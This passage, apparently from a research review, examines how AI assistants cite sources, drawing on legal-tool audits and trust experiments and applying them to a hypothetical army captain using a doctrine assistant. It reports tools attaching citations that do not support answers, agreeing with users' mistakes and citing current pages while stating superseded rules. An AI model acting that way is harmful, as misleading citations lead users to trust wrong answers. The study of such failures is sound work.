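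The separate ratings are more informative than the totals because a reference can look authoritative and still be off topic or out of date. Qwen's references ranked second for authority (3.22) but last for relevance (2.03) and accuracy (2.27). Hunyuan-TurboS scored 3.02 for authority and only 1.76 for currency. Some of Qwen's low ratings may reflect dead or invented links, which automatically received the lowest score for relevance and accuracy. In a doctrine library, every manual has authority, so authority can't help the captain judge which citations are useful.

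The number of references is no better a guide. Claude gave exactly ten every time, which Ouyang and Narechania think was probably a built-in setting, while DeepSeek averaged 2.1.

On the open web, some assistants cite more reliable sites than others. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) tested four assistants on 100 claims about topics prone to misinformation. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited non-credible ones more often. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a larger benchmark, SourceBench, which covers 3,996 cited sources. It scores freshness separately from authority, as Ouyang and Narechania's ratings do.

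Better sources did not reliably produce better answers in the health audit. Agnoli and colleagues rated the cited pages with two established checklists for health websites. Answer quality rose slightly with scores on one checklist (ρ = 0.10) and fell slightly with scores on the other (ρ = −0.05).

### Legal research tools

Like a doctrine assistant, legal research tools search a library that a publisher maintains, in which many documents have official authority and later documents can overturn earlier ones. In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of these tools for *Hallucination-Free?* (2024): Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. They registered 202 questions in advance, so that they couldn't select the ones the tools got wrong, and scored every answer by hand.

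They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. They called a correct answer with such a citation "misgrounded". The table gives the results, followed by the causes they identified. The percentages for causes are shares of each tool's hallucinated answers, and they add up to more than 100% for some tools because one answer can have several causes.

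| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, with valid citations | 65% | 42% | about 20% |
| Incomplete: no answer, or no citation for key claims | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | about 17% | about 33% | about 17% |
| Cause: poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Cause: source that doesn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Cause: reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Cause: agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

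All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a library. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, but that was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would meet the same standard. CDAO's claim that RAG ensures reliable outputs on GenAI.mil needs the same scrutiny, because a link to a real regulation doesn't show that the regulation supports the answer.

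These percentages can't be compared with citation precision, because one false sentence fails a whole answer. That penalizes long answers, and Westlaw's averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. The questions were deliberately hard, and more than a third depended on differences between jurisdictions or changes in the law. The tools have also changed since 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test. The kinds of error are therefore a better guide than the rates to what to expect from a doctrine assistant.

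Some of the errors began with retrieval. Lexis+ AI answered a question about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal cases, by relying on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term. Military terms often differ by a single word, so a similarity search over field manuals could confuse two kinds of area or two kinds of crossing in the same way.

In other cases the tool found a relevant document and misread it. Westlaw attributed a defendant's position to the court, which had only described it. The same mistake is easy to make with military documents. A manual may describe how an enemy crosses rivers, and an intelligence report may repeat what a prisoner claimed. If the assistant drops the attribution, it presents the enemy's method as doctrine or the prisoner's claim as a finding.

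The most worrying example for a doctrine tool is Lexis+ AI's answer about a California case on searching a car when the driver can't produce identification. It presented the case as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned it. The captain's assistant could make the same mistake if the new manual opened with a summary of changes listing 5 km as the replacement for the old 3 km minimum. It could give her 3 km and cite that page. A quick look might well reassure her, because the manual would be current and the figure would be on the page.

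### Correct citations and faithful citations

None of these audits tests whether the model used the source it cited. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the model to make that statement. If a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" from memory and then cites a document that agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful.

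The difference affects how long an audit result stays valid. Suppose an audit finds that 95% of an assistant's citations on river crossings are correct, and the Army then issues a manual that changes a distance from 3 km to 5 km. If the assistant answers from memory, it may keep giving 3 km, in which case the audit result will no longer apply.

Wallat and colleagues derive two tests from their definition. First, changing the relevant facts in a cited document should change the answer or make the model draw on something else, which is roughly what Abbas and colleagues tested with their altered passages. Second, adding an irrelevant document should not change the citation. Wallat and colleagues ran the second test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG.

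The model first answered questions from real Google users, with five Wikipedia passages as sources. The researchers then pasted a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", into a different document and asked again, much as Khan and Bhuyan later did with the Batman summary. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document for it 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

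The large gap suggests that the model wasn't matching words alone, because a document also had to look relevant. Command R+ most often cited the wrong document under conditions that may arise in a doctrine library, such as when all five retrieved passages are about river crossings. However, the researchers acknowledge that the test assumes pasting in the phrase doesn't change how the model reaches its answer. If the altered document did contribute to the new answer, citing it would be less clearly unfaithful.

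Unfaithful citation could also help explain why support and accuracy were unrelated in Google's AI Overviews. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Google's model may write an answer and then look for pages that agree with it, that it may answer mostly from memory, or that the web pages may be out of date. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What a curated library fixes

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits what the reader intends to do. A curated library helps most with the first. This is especially useful for field manuals, which are more like books than journal articles. In one GPT-5 condition in *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, about 62% of citations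 to journal articles were fully verifiable, compared with only 36% of citations to books. A curated library may not prevent every citation to a nonexistent source, however. Magesh and colleagues mention a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases decided in 2025.

A curated library also keeps out anonymous posts and commercial websites, as long as the assistant searches nothing else. Gemini on GenAI.mil can search the web as well as defense policy documents, so its users don't automatically get this protection.

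Curation does much less to ensure that sources support the answer, because a model can still drop a condition or attach a citation to the wrong paragraph. Ask Practical Law AI had the most carefully prepared library of the three legal tools, made up of articles by the publisher's own lawyers. It still gave almost as many hallucinated answers as accurate ones, and its narrow library probably explains why so many other answers were incomplete. Models have improved since 2024 and probably misread sources less often, but the 2026 web audits still found many cited pages that were relevant but didn't support the claim.

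Curators can reduce the amount of superseded material but not easily eliminate it. Manuals should be easier to manage than case law because a new edition normally replaces the whole of the old one, so a label showing the old edition's status can exclude every outdated paragraph at once. A court may overrule one point in a decision and leave the rest standing. Lessons-learned and intelligence reports are more like court decisions, since a later report may correct a single detail.

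A status label can also mislead, because it describes the document and not the rule that the assistant takes from it. In answer to a question that Magesh and colleagues asked before their main test, Lexis+ AI applied an abortion standard that the US Supreme Court had abolished. It cited a lower-court case that had not been overturned and showed a positive status symbol beside it. A lessons-learned report from 2022 could mislead the captain in the same way, because no newer edition will ever replace it, but the unit that wrote it may have been following the old 3 km rule.

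Hiding outdated sources can make such errors harder to find. Magesh and colleagues saw Westlaw state rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. They suspect that the system added citations after writing the answer and left out any case with a warning flag. A military assistant could likewise use superseded manuals without citing them if it removed them from its citations but not from the passages given to the model. The captain would still get the 3 km figure, but not the reference to the old manual that might have shown her the figure was out of date.

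## Experiments on whether citations raise reported trust

A citation that fails to support its sentence does more harm if it also makes the reader believe the sentence. When a captain reads that holding areas should lie at least 3 km back, the citation "paragraph 4-17" may make her surer of the figure, or she may hardly notice it. Three experiments tested whether people trust AI answers more when the answers come with sources. Citations raised trust ratings slightly in two of them, but in the third, source labels did not raise trust significantly. All three used online panels of the general public, and none tested a tool that searches doctrine.

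### Valid and random web links

Ding and colleagues ran their experiment in March 2024 with 303 people from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each participant asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own choice, and it answered each in at most three sentences. After each answer, the participant rated their trust in it on a slider from 1 to 10.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see zero, one or five citations with every answer. The citations were bare numerals, and hovering over one showed a web address. Some participants got valid citations, taken from the top Google results for the text of the answer. Others got random citations, which were real addresses the software had found for earlier participants' questions and so could be unrelated to their own.

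Mean trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The gap between one citation and five was well within chance. To separate valid from random citations, Ding and colleagues fitted a regression that also controlled for age, education, politics and other characteristics. Leaving those out, it says

predicted trust = baseline + 0.394 × (has a citation) − 0.268 × (the citation is random),

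where each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. A valid citation therefore adds 0.394 points. A random one adds 0.394 − 0.268, or about 0.13 points, which is a third of the gain.

Ding and colleagues state in their abstract that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random". Trust was 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none, but the researchers don't report a test of this difference across all answers. A rough calculation from the group sizes and the spread of the ratings gives a standard error of about 0.1, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance.

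The small group of answers with random citations that participants had checked by hovering averaged 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers with no citations, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.38). This comparison doesn't settle the matter either. Participants checked only about a tenth of the answers with citations, and they may have picked ones they already doubted, so that doubt could explain the low ratings instead of the links.

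*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), the version published by the AAAI artificial intelligence conference, repeats the claim about random citations and reports the same results. It omits the regression tables but adds links to the data and code, so other researchers should be able to run the missing test.

The drop in trust from random citations is hard to explain. A participant who didn't hover over a citation saw the same numeral whether the link was valid or random, so a random link could directly lower trust only in the answers that people checked. People checked a tenth of the answers, so trust in those answers would have had to fall by more than 2.5 points to lower the overall average by 0.268. Those answers averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all cited answers. Ding and colleagues also tested whether finding a random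 link made participants suspicious of later answers, and they found no significant drop in trust over the next three.

Chance differences between the people in the two groups may account for much of the penalty. Only 87 people saw random citations and 110 saw valid ones, but the regression treats the roughly 3,000 ratings in the study as if each came from a different person. Someone who gives the first answer a 9 will probably rate the other nine answers highly too. With ten ratings per person, the standard errors should be larger by a factor of

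√(1 + 9ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between two ratings from the same person. Ding and colleagues don't report ρ. If it were 0.3, the factor would be 1.9. The gain from citations would then be 0.39 plus or minus 0.34, which is still distinguishable from zero, and the penalty for randomness would be 0.27 plus or minus 0.33, which is not.

The coefficients also fit the raw averages poorly. They imply that cited answers average about 0.28 points more than uncited ones, but the actual gap was 0.41. The demographic controls may explain part of this discrepancy. The regression may also have marked some people in the no-citation group as "random", in which case 0.13 would not measure the effect of a random citation.

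The claim in the abstract is still plausible, because if most participants never saw where the links led, random citations should have raised trust about as much as valid ones. The experiment is good evidence that numerals after an answer raise trust a little, but weak evidence about how much link quality matters.

"Valid" is also a weaker standard here than in an audit, because Ding and colleagues don't report checking whether the Google results supported the answers. The experiment therefore compared links that were probably on topic with links that almost certainly weren't. In the captain's case, a random citation would be a paragraph about field laundry. A paragraph about holding areas that gives no distance would have counted as valid, although the audits suggest that this kind of failure is more common.

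Other features of the study also limit how well its results apply to staff work. Cited answers took slightly longer to appear because of the extra Google search, and the wait may have affected the ratings. Participants chose their own questions, so they may have known many of the answers. A captain asking about an unfamiliar kind of operation has less knowledge to fall back on, so a citation might influence her more. Factual questions scored 0.374 points higher than others, nearly as large a difference as the one citations made. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, helped pay for the study, but the participants were ordinary Prolific users.

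### Good and bad references on the same answers

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger experiment, begun later the same month, in which everyone read the same nine answers. The 4,927 participants were US adults, also recruited through Prolific, who roughly matched the population by age, gender and ethnicity. The answers came from Google's AI search and covered public issues such as gun control, inflation and vaccine schedules. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. The trust score was the average of these five ratings, with bias reversed. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

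One group saw only the text, and the others saw the same text with one addition or change. The table shows how each group's average on the 7-point scales differed from the text-only group's.

| What the group saw | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Clickable references | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| A statement that the answer did not come from AI | +0.043 | +0.141 |
| The share of users who found such answers helpful | +0.018 | +0.022 |
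| An explanation of how AI search works | −0.011 | +0.011 |
| Color highlighting of more and less certain statements | −0.157 | −0.179 |

References raised trust the most, but only by 0.091 points, or about 0.08 standard deviations. This is roughly half the effect that Ding and colleagues found for citations. Highlighting uncertain statements lowered trust by more than references raised it.

The main analysis again treats several ratings from one person as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Li and Aral also ran a test that can avoid this problem, reshuffling the group assignments 500 times and counting how often chance alone produced a difference as large as the observed one. For references, this happened in 3% of reshuffles for trust and 4.4% for sharing. The gain is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the p-value below 0.001 in their main table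 suggests. The small trust advantage for answers described as not coming from AI was not statistically significant in the reshuffling test.

The gain also depended on the subject. References significantly raised trust on three of the nine topics: inflation, jobs replaced by AI, and civilian oversight of the police. They made no significant difference on gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. A separate test also indicated that the effect varied between topics, which matters because a result can be significant on one topic and not another by chance. References may affect trust less on gun control and immigration because many people already have firm opinions about them. That would not explain the lack of a significant effect on vaccine schedules, where most people probably don't know the answer.

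References raised reported trust more among participants who had no college degree and among those who worked outside technology. Most US military officers have a degree, so the average gain may overstate the effect on a brigade staff. How often participants used AI made no significant difference.

To test whether the quality of the references mattered, Li and Aral made a second version of seven of the nine answers, each with one bad reference. Each participant in the references group saw the bad version of three of these answers, chosen at random. Trust was 0.021 points lower for those answers, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants also did not become warier if the first answer they saw had a bad reference.

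Li and Aral conclude from this that references raise trust even when they are incorrect or hallucinated. The evidence supports a narrower claim, because the other references in each answer did not change. One bad reference among several good ones lowered trust by at most about 0.05 points, judging by the confidence interval. An answer with only bad references might lower trust more.

Most of the bad references were also broken links, which a curated library should rarely produce. Five answers had a broken link and only two had a working link to an irrelevant page, so the experiment provides the least evidence about the kind of bad citation that a doctrine assistant is most likely to show. For those two answers, the estimated change in trust was −0.009, with a confidence interval from about −0.14 to +0.12. An irrelevant link could therefore have cancelled the whole gain from references or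 had no effect.

Li and Aral left the two remaining answers out of the comparison because Google's own versions were already faulty. The answer about fighting inflation included measures that governments use against the opposite problem, deflation, such as spending more and cutting taxes. This was one of the three topics on which references significantly raised trust, even though one of the references, "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", had a title that pointed to the mistake. References made no significant difference to trust in the other faulty answer, which was about vaccines.

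In a military version of the inflation answer, the assistant might tell a captain how to place holding areas for an attack across a river and cite a chapter called "Crossings During a Withdrawal". The title should make her doubt the citation, but it will do so only if she reads it and knows why the difference between a withdrawal and an attack matters.

### Source labels before and after the truth comes out

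*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and newest of the three experiments. The participants were 5,151 US adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly. In June 2025, each looked for at least 30 seconds at one phone screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some of the answers were wrong, and the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

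Under the answer, participants saw source icons, one of three displays of the chatbot's confidence, source icons and a sentence about how widely the sources agreed, or nothing. They rated the chatbot on scales from 1 to 5, then rated it again after learning whether the answer was right.

Before participants learned the truth, they reported significantly more trust with source icons than with only one alternative, a percentage showing the chatbot's confidence (d = 0.16 standard deviations). Their trust with source icons did not differ significantly from their trust with no display. The type of display accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in trust.

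This result is compatible with the small gains in the other two experiments. Only about 1,040 of the 5,151 participants saw icons alone or nothing, while the rest saw some indication of confidence. A comparison between groups of that size would usually fail to detect an effect as small as Li and Aral's. The icons also differed from real citations because they appeared in a screenshot and participants could not click them.

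Participants could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, giving them average accuracy ratings of 3.78 and 3.63. This difficulty may give people more reason to look for other signals, but source icons didn't significantly change participants' accuracy ratings.

Once participants knew whether the answer was right, their trust no longer differed between displays. They then trusted right answers almost two standard deviations more than wrong ones. Among people who had seen some display of confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one.

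Warren and colleagues conclude from this that accuracy matters most to how people see a chatbot. In staff work, however, users aren't shown the correct answer on the next screen. If the captain puts her holding areas 3 km back and no shells land there, the answer will seem right, even if the current manual requires 5 km and the enemy was short of ammunition. She may also hand the plan to someone else and never learn how it went. Any extra trust a citation creates at the start could therefore last much longer than it did in the experiment.

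Participants trusted the medical answer less than the gardening answer (d = 0.25) and the math answer (d = 0.15) before they learned the truth, and they still trusted it least afterward. Warren and colleagues suggest that people weigh sources and confidence displays against the risk involved. If so, a staff officer might be more careful with an answer about enemy rockets than with one about parking trucks.

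But each topic had only one question, so the results can't show whether participants were cautious about medicine in general or were reacting to one answer full of drug doses. Warren and colleagues also write that confidence displays seemed to work less well for the medical question, but in their analysis, the displays' effect on accuracy ratings did not differ significantly by topic.

### The number of citations and the expertise of the reader

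A reader may also take several citations as a better sign than one. Ding and colleagues found no difference between one and five, but Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, found that users favored answers with more. On their website, people put a question to two anonymous AI search tools and voted for the answer they preferred. The researchers collected more than 12,000 votes over seven weeks and used a model in which

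chance that answer A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−d),

where d adds up the differences between the two answers, each multiplied by a coefficient. If nothing else differs, a coefficient of 0 means that a feature has no bearing on the vote. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209.

For about 800 conversations, software also checked whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Voters apparently favored irrelevant citations nearly as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285 respectively. An increase of one unit in either, on the model's standardized scale, would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%.

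Nobody assigned the citations at random, and Miroyan and colleagues describe the analysis as purely correlational. An answer with many irrelevant citations may also be longer or more thorough, and length had a larger coefficient (0.334) than any of these. People may also prefer an answer without trusting it more. Unlike in the experiments, however, real tools had produced the irrelevant citations, and the voters had asked the questions for their own purposes.

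Expert readers seem to respond differently to citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analyzed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers chose between two cited answers to a scientific question. With other features held constant, an answer's chance of being chosen fell by 3.5 percentage points for each standard deviation of extra citations. It rose by 1.8 points when the citations covered more sources. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, judges with PhD-level training also marked down answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.

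Readers can see that kind of mismatch without opening a source, so this result doesn't show that experts notice when a source fails to support a claim. These comparisons are also correlational, and every answer had at least one citation, so they can't show whether experts prefer a cited answer to an uncited one. They do suggest that an engineer officer reading about river crossings would be less impressed by a long row of citations than the voters in *Search Arena* were. The captain is an expert in some of the subjects she asks about and a beginner in others, and she probably needs the assistant most where she is a beginner.

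Hou and colleagues also tested whether the researchers preferred answers with newer sources, and found no significant preference. An old scientific paper can still be right, so the researchers may have had little reason to check dates. A staff officer who ignored the dates of doctrine sources would miss superseded manuals.

*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for citations. Participants saw two answers from RAG systems, one of which was objectively better, and chose the one they found more trustworthy. They did this with and without extra information, which was either the answers' sources, how well their facts were grounded, or how much of the subject they covered. The extra information significantly helped participants choose the better answer, so in the right setting it can make trust more accurate and not merely higher. But clarity, practical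 usefulness and prior knowledge also strongly influenced the choice, and the captain normally sees only one answer, with no worse one to compare it with.

### Why a citation might persuade someone who doesn't open it

Ding and colleagues offer two explanations. One is social proof, the tendency to treat other people's behavior as a guide to what is right. A citation suggests that somebody else supports the answer, even though whoever wrote the cited page has never seen that answer.

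Li and Aral found that readers respond to other people's approval. Trust was 0.213 points higher when a note said that most users had found such answers helpful than when it said that few had. This makes social proof a plausible cause, but it doesn't show that readers see a citation as a kind of approval. If they did, five sources should persuade more than one, but in Ding and colleagues' experiment they didn't. The researchers suggest that one good source may be enough and that more add little.

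Their other explanation is that readers trust a tool because they could check its sources. Showing sources makes the tool seem transparent, which may reassure readers who never open the links. In a headquarters, a whole staff could reason this way. The captain sees that anyone could check paragraph 4-17, assumes somebody would have complained if it were wrong, and doesn't check it herself, and her colleagues do the same.

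On this account, a citation with a working link should persuade more than the same citation as plain text. None of the three experiments compared the two. Warren and colleagues found no significant gain in trust from icons that nobody could click, which is consistent with this account, but their experiment differed from the others in too many ways for the result to be strong evidence.

Li and Aral attribute the effect to a "veneer of rigor". Careful writers use references, so an answer that has them looks careful. One of the eight people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed, a 17-year-old, said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". If this appearance is what raises trust, a doctrine assistant may raise it more than the tools in these experiments did. Ding and colleagues' participants saw only a numeral unless they hovered over it, while the captain sees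 the name of an official manual and a paragraph number, which look rigorous even before she clicks on anything.

These explanations are hard to tell apart because they all predict the main result. Someone who doesn't open a source can't tell whether it supports the answer, so a bad citation should raise trust about as much as a good one, whether the reader is responding to apparent approval, openness or care. More experiments with random links won't help much. More useful experiments would show people the same citation with and without a working link, or keep the link and change the publisher's name.

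A less worrying possibility is that people have learned from experience that texts with sources are more accurate than texts without them, which would make it reasonable to give a cited answer slightly more credit. This habit misleads them only when a tool cites sources for right and wrong answers alike, and the remedy would then be to tell users that it does so.

### What trust ratings cannot show about decisions

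We can't tell from these ratings how much of the extra trust is excessive. None of the increase is justified when the citation is random, though some of it may be when the citation is valid. A rating of 8 out of 10 doesn't mean that the reader thinks the answer has an 80% chance of being right, so the 0.4 points in Ding and colleagues' experiment can't be compared with the one percentage point that a citation justified in the earlier example.

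Average trust ratings also don't show which answers people trusted more. Extra trust is useful when an answer is correct but harmful otherwise. Ding and colleagues don't report scoring ChatGPT's answers for accuracy, and Li and Aral gave every participant the same text on each topic, so neither study's overall results can show whether citations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Even a clear rise in trust may leave behavior unchanged. Suppose the captain uses any figure she trusts at 7 out of 10 or more. A citation that raises her trust from 7.7 to 8.1 doesn't change her decision, because she would have used the figure anyway. If it raises her trust from 6.8 to 7.2, she uses the figure and places the holding areas on the map at 3 km. The effect on decisions depends on how many readers are just below their own threshold.

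The participants' ratings also had no consequences for them. Ding and colleagues paid each person $2 and Li and Aral paid $2.40, regardless of how much trust the person reported. Warren and colleagues note that their participants had little reason to study the sources because no decision followed. An officer whose plan depends on the answer has more reason to be careful, but she may also have less time.

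## Experiments on whether citations improve decisions

A citation improves decisions if it leads people to accept more right answers or reject more wrong ones. To test this, researchers need answers they know to be right or wrong, and participants who must act on them, such as by committing to an answer of their own.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research of this kind and separates skepticism (recognizing that an answer may be wrong) and verification (checking it against another source) from reliance. All 18 studies in its table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism, so researchers often know that a decision changed but not why. Verification can also fail, as when the captain checks her 3 km figure against a superseded manual.

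### Sources beside right and wrong answers

The strongest evidence in favor of citations comes from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In August 2024, they asked 308 US adults from Prolific eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a prepared response from "Theta", a fictitious language model. The responses varied in whether they were correct, whether they included an explanation, and whether they included three links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, so Theta was wrong half the time, but the researchers didn't tell them this. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

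The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta and how confident they were in their own final answer on a 1-to-7 scale.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was right | Confidence when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
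| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

When answers came without explanations, adding sources cut agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raised agreement with right ones by about 6. The evidence for the difference between these two effects (p = 0.002) is stronger than the evidence for either effect alone. Sources made people more selective about which answers they agreed with, but total agreement hardly changed, averaging 72.7% without sources and 70.8% with them.

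When answers came without supporting material, participants followed wrong ones more often than right ones because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right. The wrong answers to these questions usually sounded more plausible. A captain who knows something about river crossings would be better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so sources might change her decisions less.

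The protection was also far from complete, since more than two thirds of participants still followed a wrong answer that came with sources. Participants were more confident on average when the wrong answer had sources than when it did not (5.43 against 4.92), and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question (47.1% against 65.3%). The confidence average includes people who had rejected Theta's answer and had good reason to feel sure, but most had accepted it. In a headquarters, fewer officers might draw the holding areas in the wrong place, but those who do might be less inclined to phone the engineers first.

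Sources appeared to protect people less from wrong answers that came with an explanation. Adding sources lowered agreement with those answers by 5.9 points, compared with 10 points when there was no explanation, although that difference could be due to chance. Most assistants give both explanations and sources. In this experiment, wrong answers with both got 76.9% agreement, about the same as wrong answers given in a single sentence with neither.

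Whether to include the explanation depends partly on how often the tool is right. If a is the share of its answers that are right, then

share of correct decisions = a × (agreement when right) + (1 − a) × (1 − agreement when wrong).

When a tool is right half the time, people make correct decisions 52.6% of the time with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and explanations. When it is right 80% of the time, the figures are 65.1% and 68.5%. Adding explanations leads to more correct decisions once the tool is right more than about 57% of the time, provided that people treat a better tool as they treated Theta.

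Explanations raise the average, but they also lead users to follow more wrong answers. Out of 1,000 answers from the 80% tool, users shown explanations would follow 154 wrong ones instead of 136, and reject 161 right ones instead of 213. If rejecting a right answer only means a phone call for the captain, while following a wrong one puts trucks within artillery range, she may be better off without explanations, despite the lower average.

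An explanation can also help people notice that an answer is wrong. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the population figures it gave were 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. Participants followed wrong answers with contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Kim and colleagues had not planned these contradictions, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

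### What clicking adds

When Theta was wrong and gave sources, participants who clicked on at least one source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, against 24.2% for those who didn't click. When Theta was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%.

Participants chose whether to click, so the 13-point difference in accuracy when the answer shown was wrong can't be taken as the effect of clicking. Those who clicked may have been more careful, or may already have doubted the answer, and either could have led them to reject it without any sources. They also spent about twice as long on the question, and some of that time may have gone into thinking rather than reading the sources. But if participants clicked mainly on the questions that puzzled them most, the comparison understates how much the sources helped.

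Sources were randomly assigned. When Theta was wrong, participants got 19.5% of the questions right without sources and 27.4% with them, counting answers with and without explanations together. They clicked in a quarter of the cases with sources. If sources helped only when somebody clicked, the people who didn't click would have scored 24.2% without sources, just as they did with them, and the people who did click would have had to score about 5% without sources to produce the 19.5% average. That is implausibly low for people who seem to have taken more care. So either the visible web addresses helped some people who never opened them, or part of the pattern is chance. An experiment that required a random half of participants to open the source would show more clearly whether opening it helps.

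A smaller study by the same researchers shows how reading a source can help. Sixteen people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. One had to work out how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. The participant accepted its response at first, then checked the sources and corrected the answer. Across the study, people checked sources on 30 occasions and still ended up agreeing with a wrong answer on four of them.

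### Full texts, passages and model explanations

A language-model tool can support an answer with a link to a whole manual, the passages that a search picked out, or the model's own explanation of why the answer is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these three forms of support in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They recruited 162 people through Prolific and gave each of them 15 answers that a language model had supposedly extracted from three news articles about protecting threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong, including one that placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada.

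Each participant judged whether the answers were correct. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, and a third read a model's explanation. The analysis left out participants who mostly ignored this material, so the experiment shows how well people judge answers when they check the material, but not how often they check it.

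Irons and colleagues report how many judgments were correct and how many answers people accepted. Together, these give the share of wrong answers that each group caught:

wrong answers caught = (judgments correct − answers accepted + 30%) / 60%.

| | Full article | Three passages | Model explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judgments correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
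| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they made different mistakes. People who read explanations missed more than half of the wrong answers and made up for it by accepting nearly all the right ones. Those who read passages caught the most wrong answers but also rejected the most right ones.

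The setup probably made the explanations especially persuasive. The researchers told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer, but they had prompted the model to justify the answer, whether it was right or wrong. The model sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. Explanations that gave the case for and against an answer might mislead people less.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (how coherent and understandable it seems) from its utility (whether it helps the user reach a goal). Irons and colleagues' results show that the two can differ greatly. Participants who saw the explanations rated them significantly more useful than others rated the full article, although the explanations made errors harder to find. They also trusted the original answers more (5.4 out of 7, against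 4.1 with the full article).

When an answer drew on several parts of the text, such as a list of threats to a species, people with the full article judged it significantly more accurately than people with explanations. They also scored somewhat higher than people with passages, but that difference could be due to chance. A captain asking for one distance may need only paragraph 4-17, but if she asks for all the conditions on placing a holding area, three passages may leave out an important one.

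These participants were members of the public, and their only job was to look for errors. Staff officers use answers to do other work, so they may check them less carefully, although they know the subject better and have more at stake. The experiment also counted an answer as correct if it agreed with the article, so it couldn't test whether people notice an outdated source.

Citations can also point to a calculation. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built a tool that answers questions about website visits and lets users hover over a figure to see the steps behind it. They tested it in two experiments with 90 people each. In the first, every claim was correct, and people rated the claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. In the second, some claims were wrong, and people rated those as less accurate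 with citations than with program code or no explanation.

A good citation should produce that pattern, but each half of the pattern comes from a separate experiment, and both experiments measured ratings, not decisions. Such a citation could show a logistics officer that a fuel estimate left out one battalion.

### Search results and mismatched citations

*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 560 people rated nine answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Three answers were true, three contained a small error and three a large one. In the answers about swallowing gum, the small error was that gum can often block the intestines, and the large error was that it wraps around the organs and causes uncontrollable laughter. One group saw only the answers, another also saw screenshots of the top three Google results, and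 a third ran their own search.

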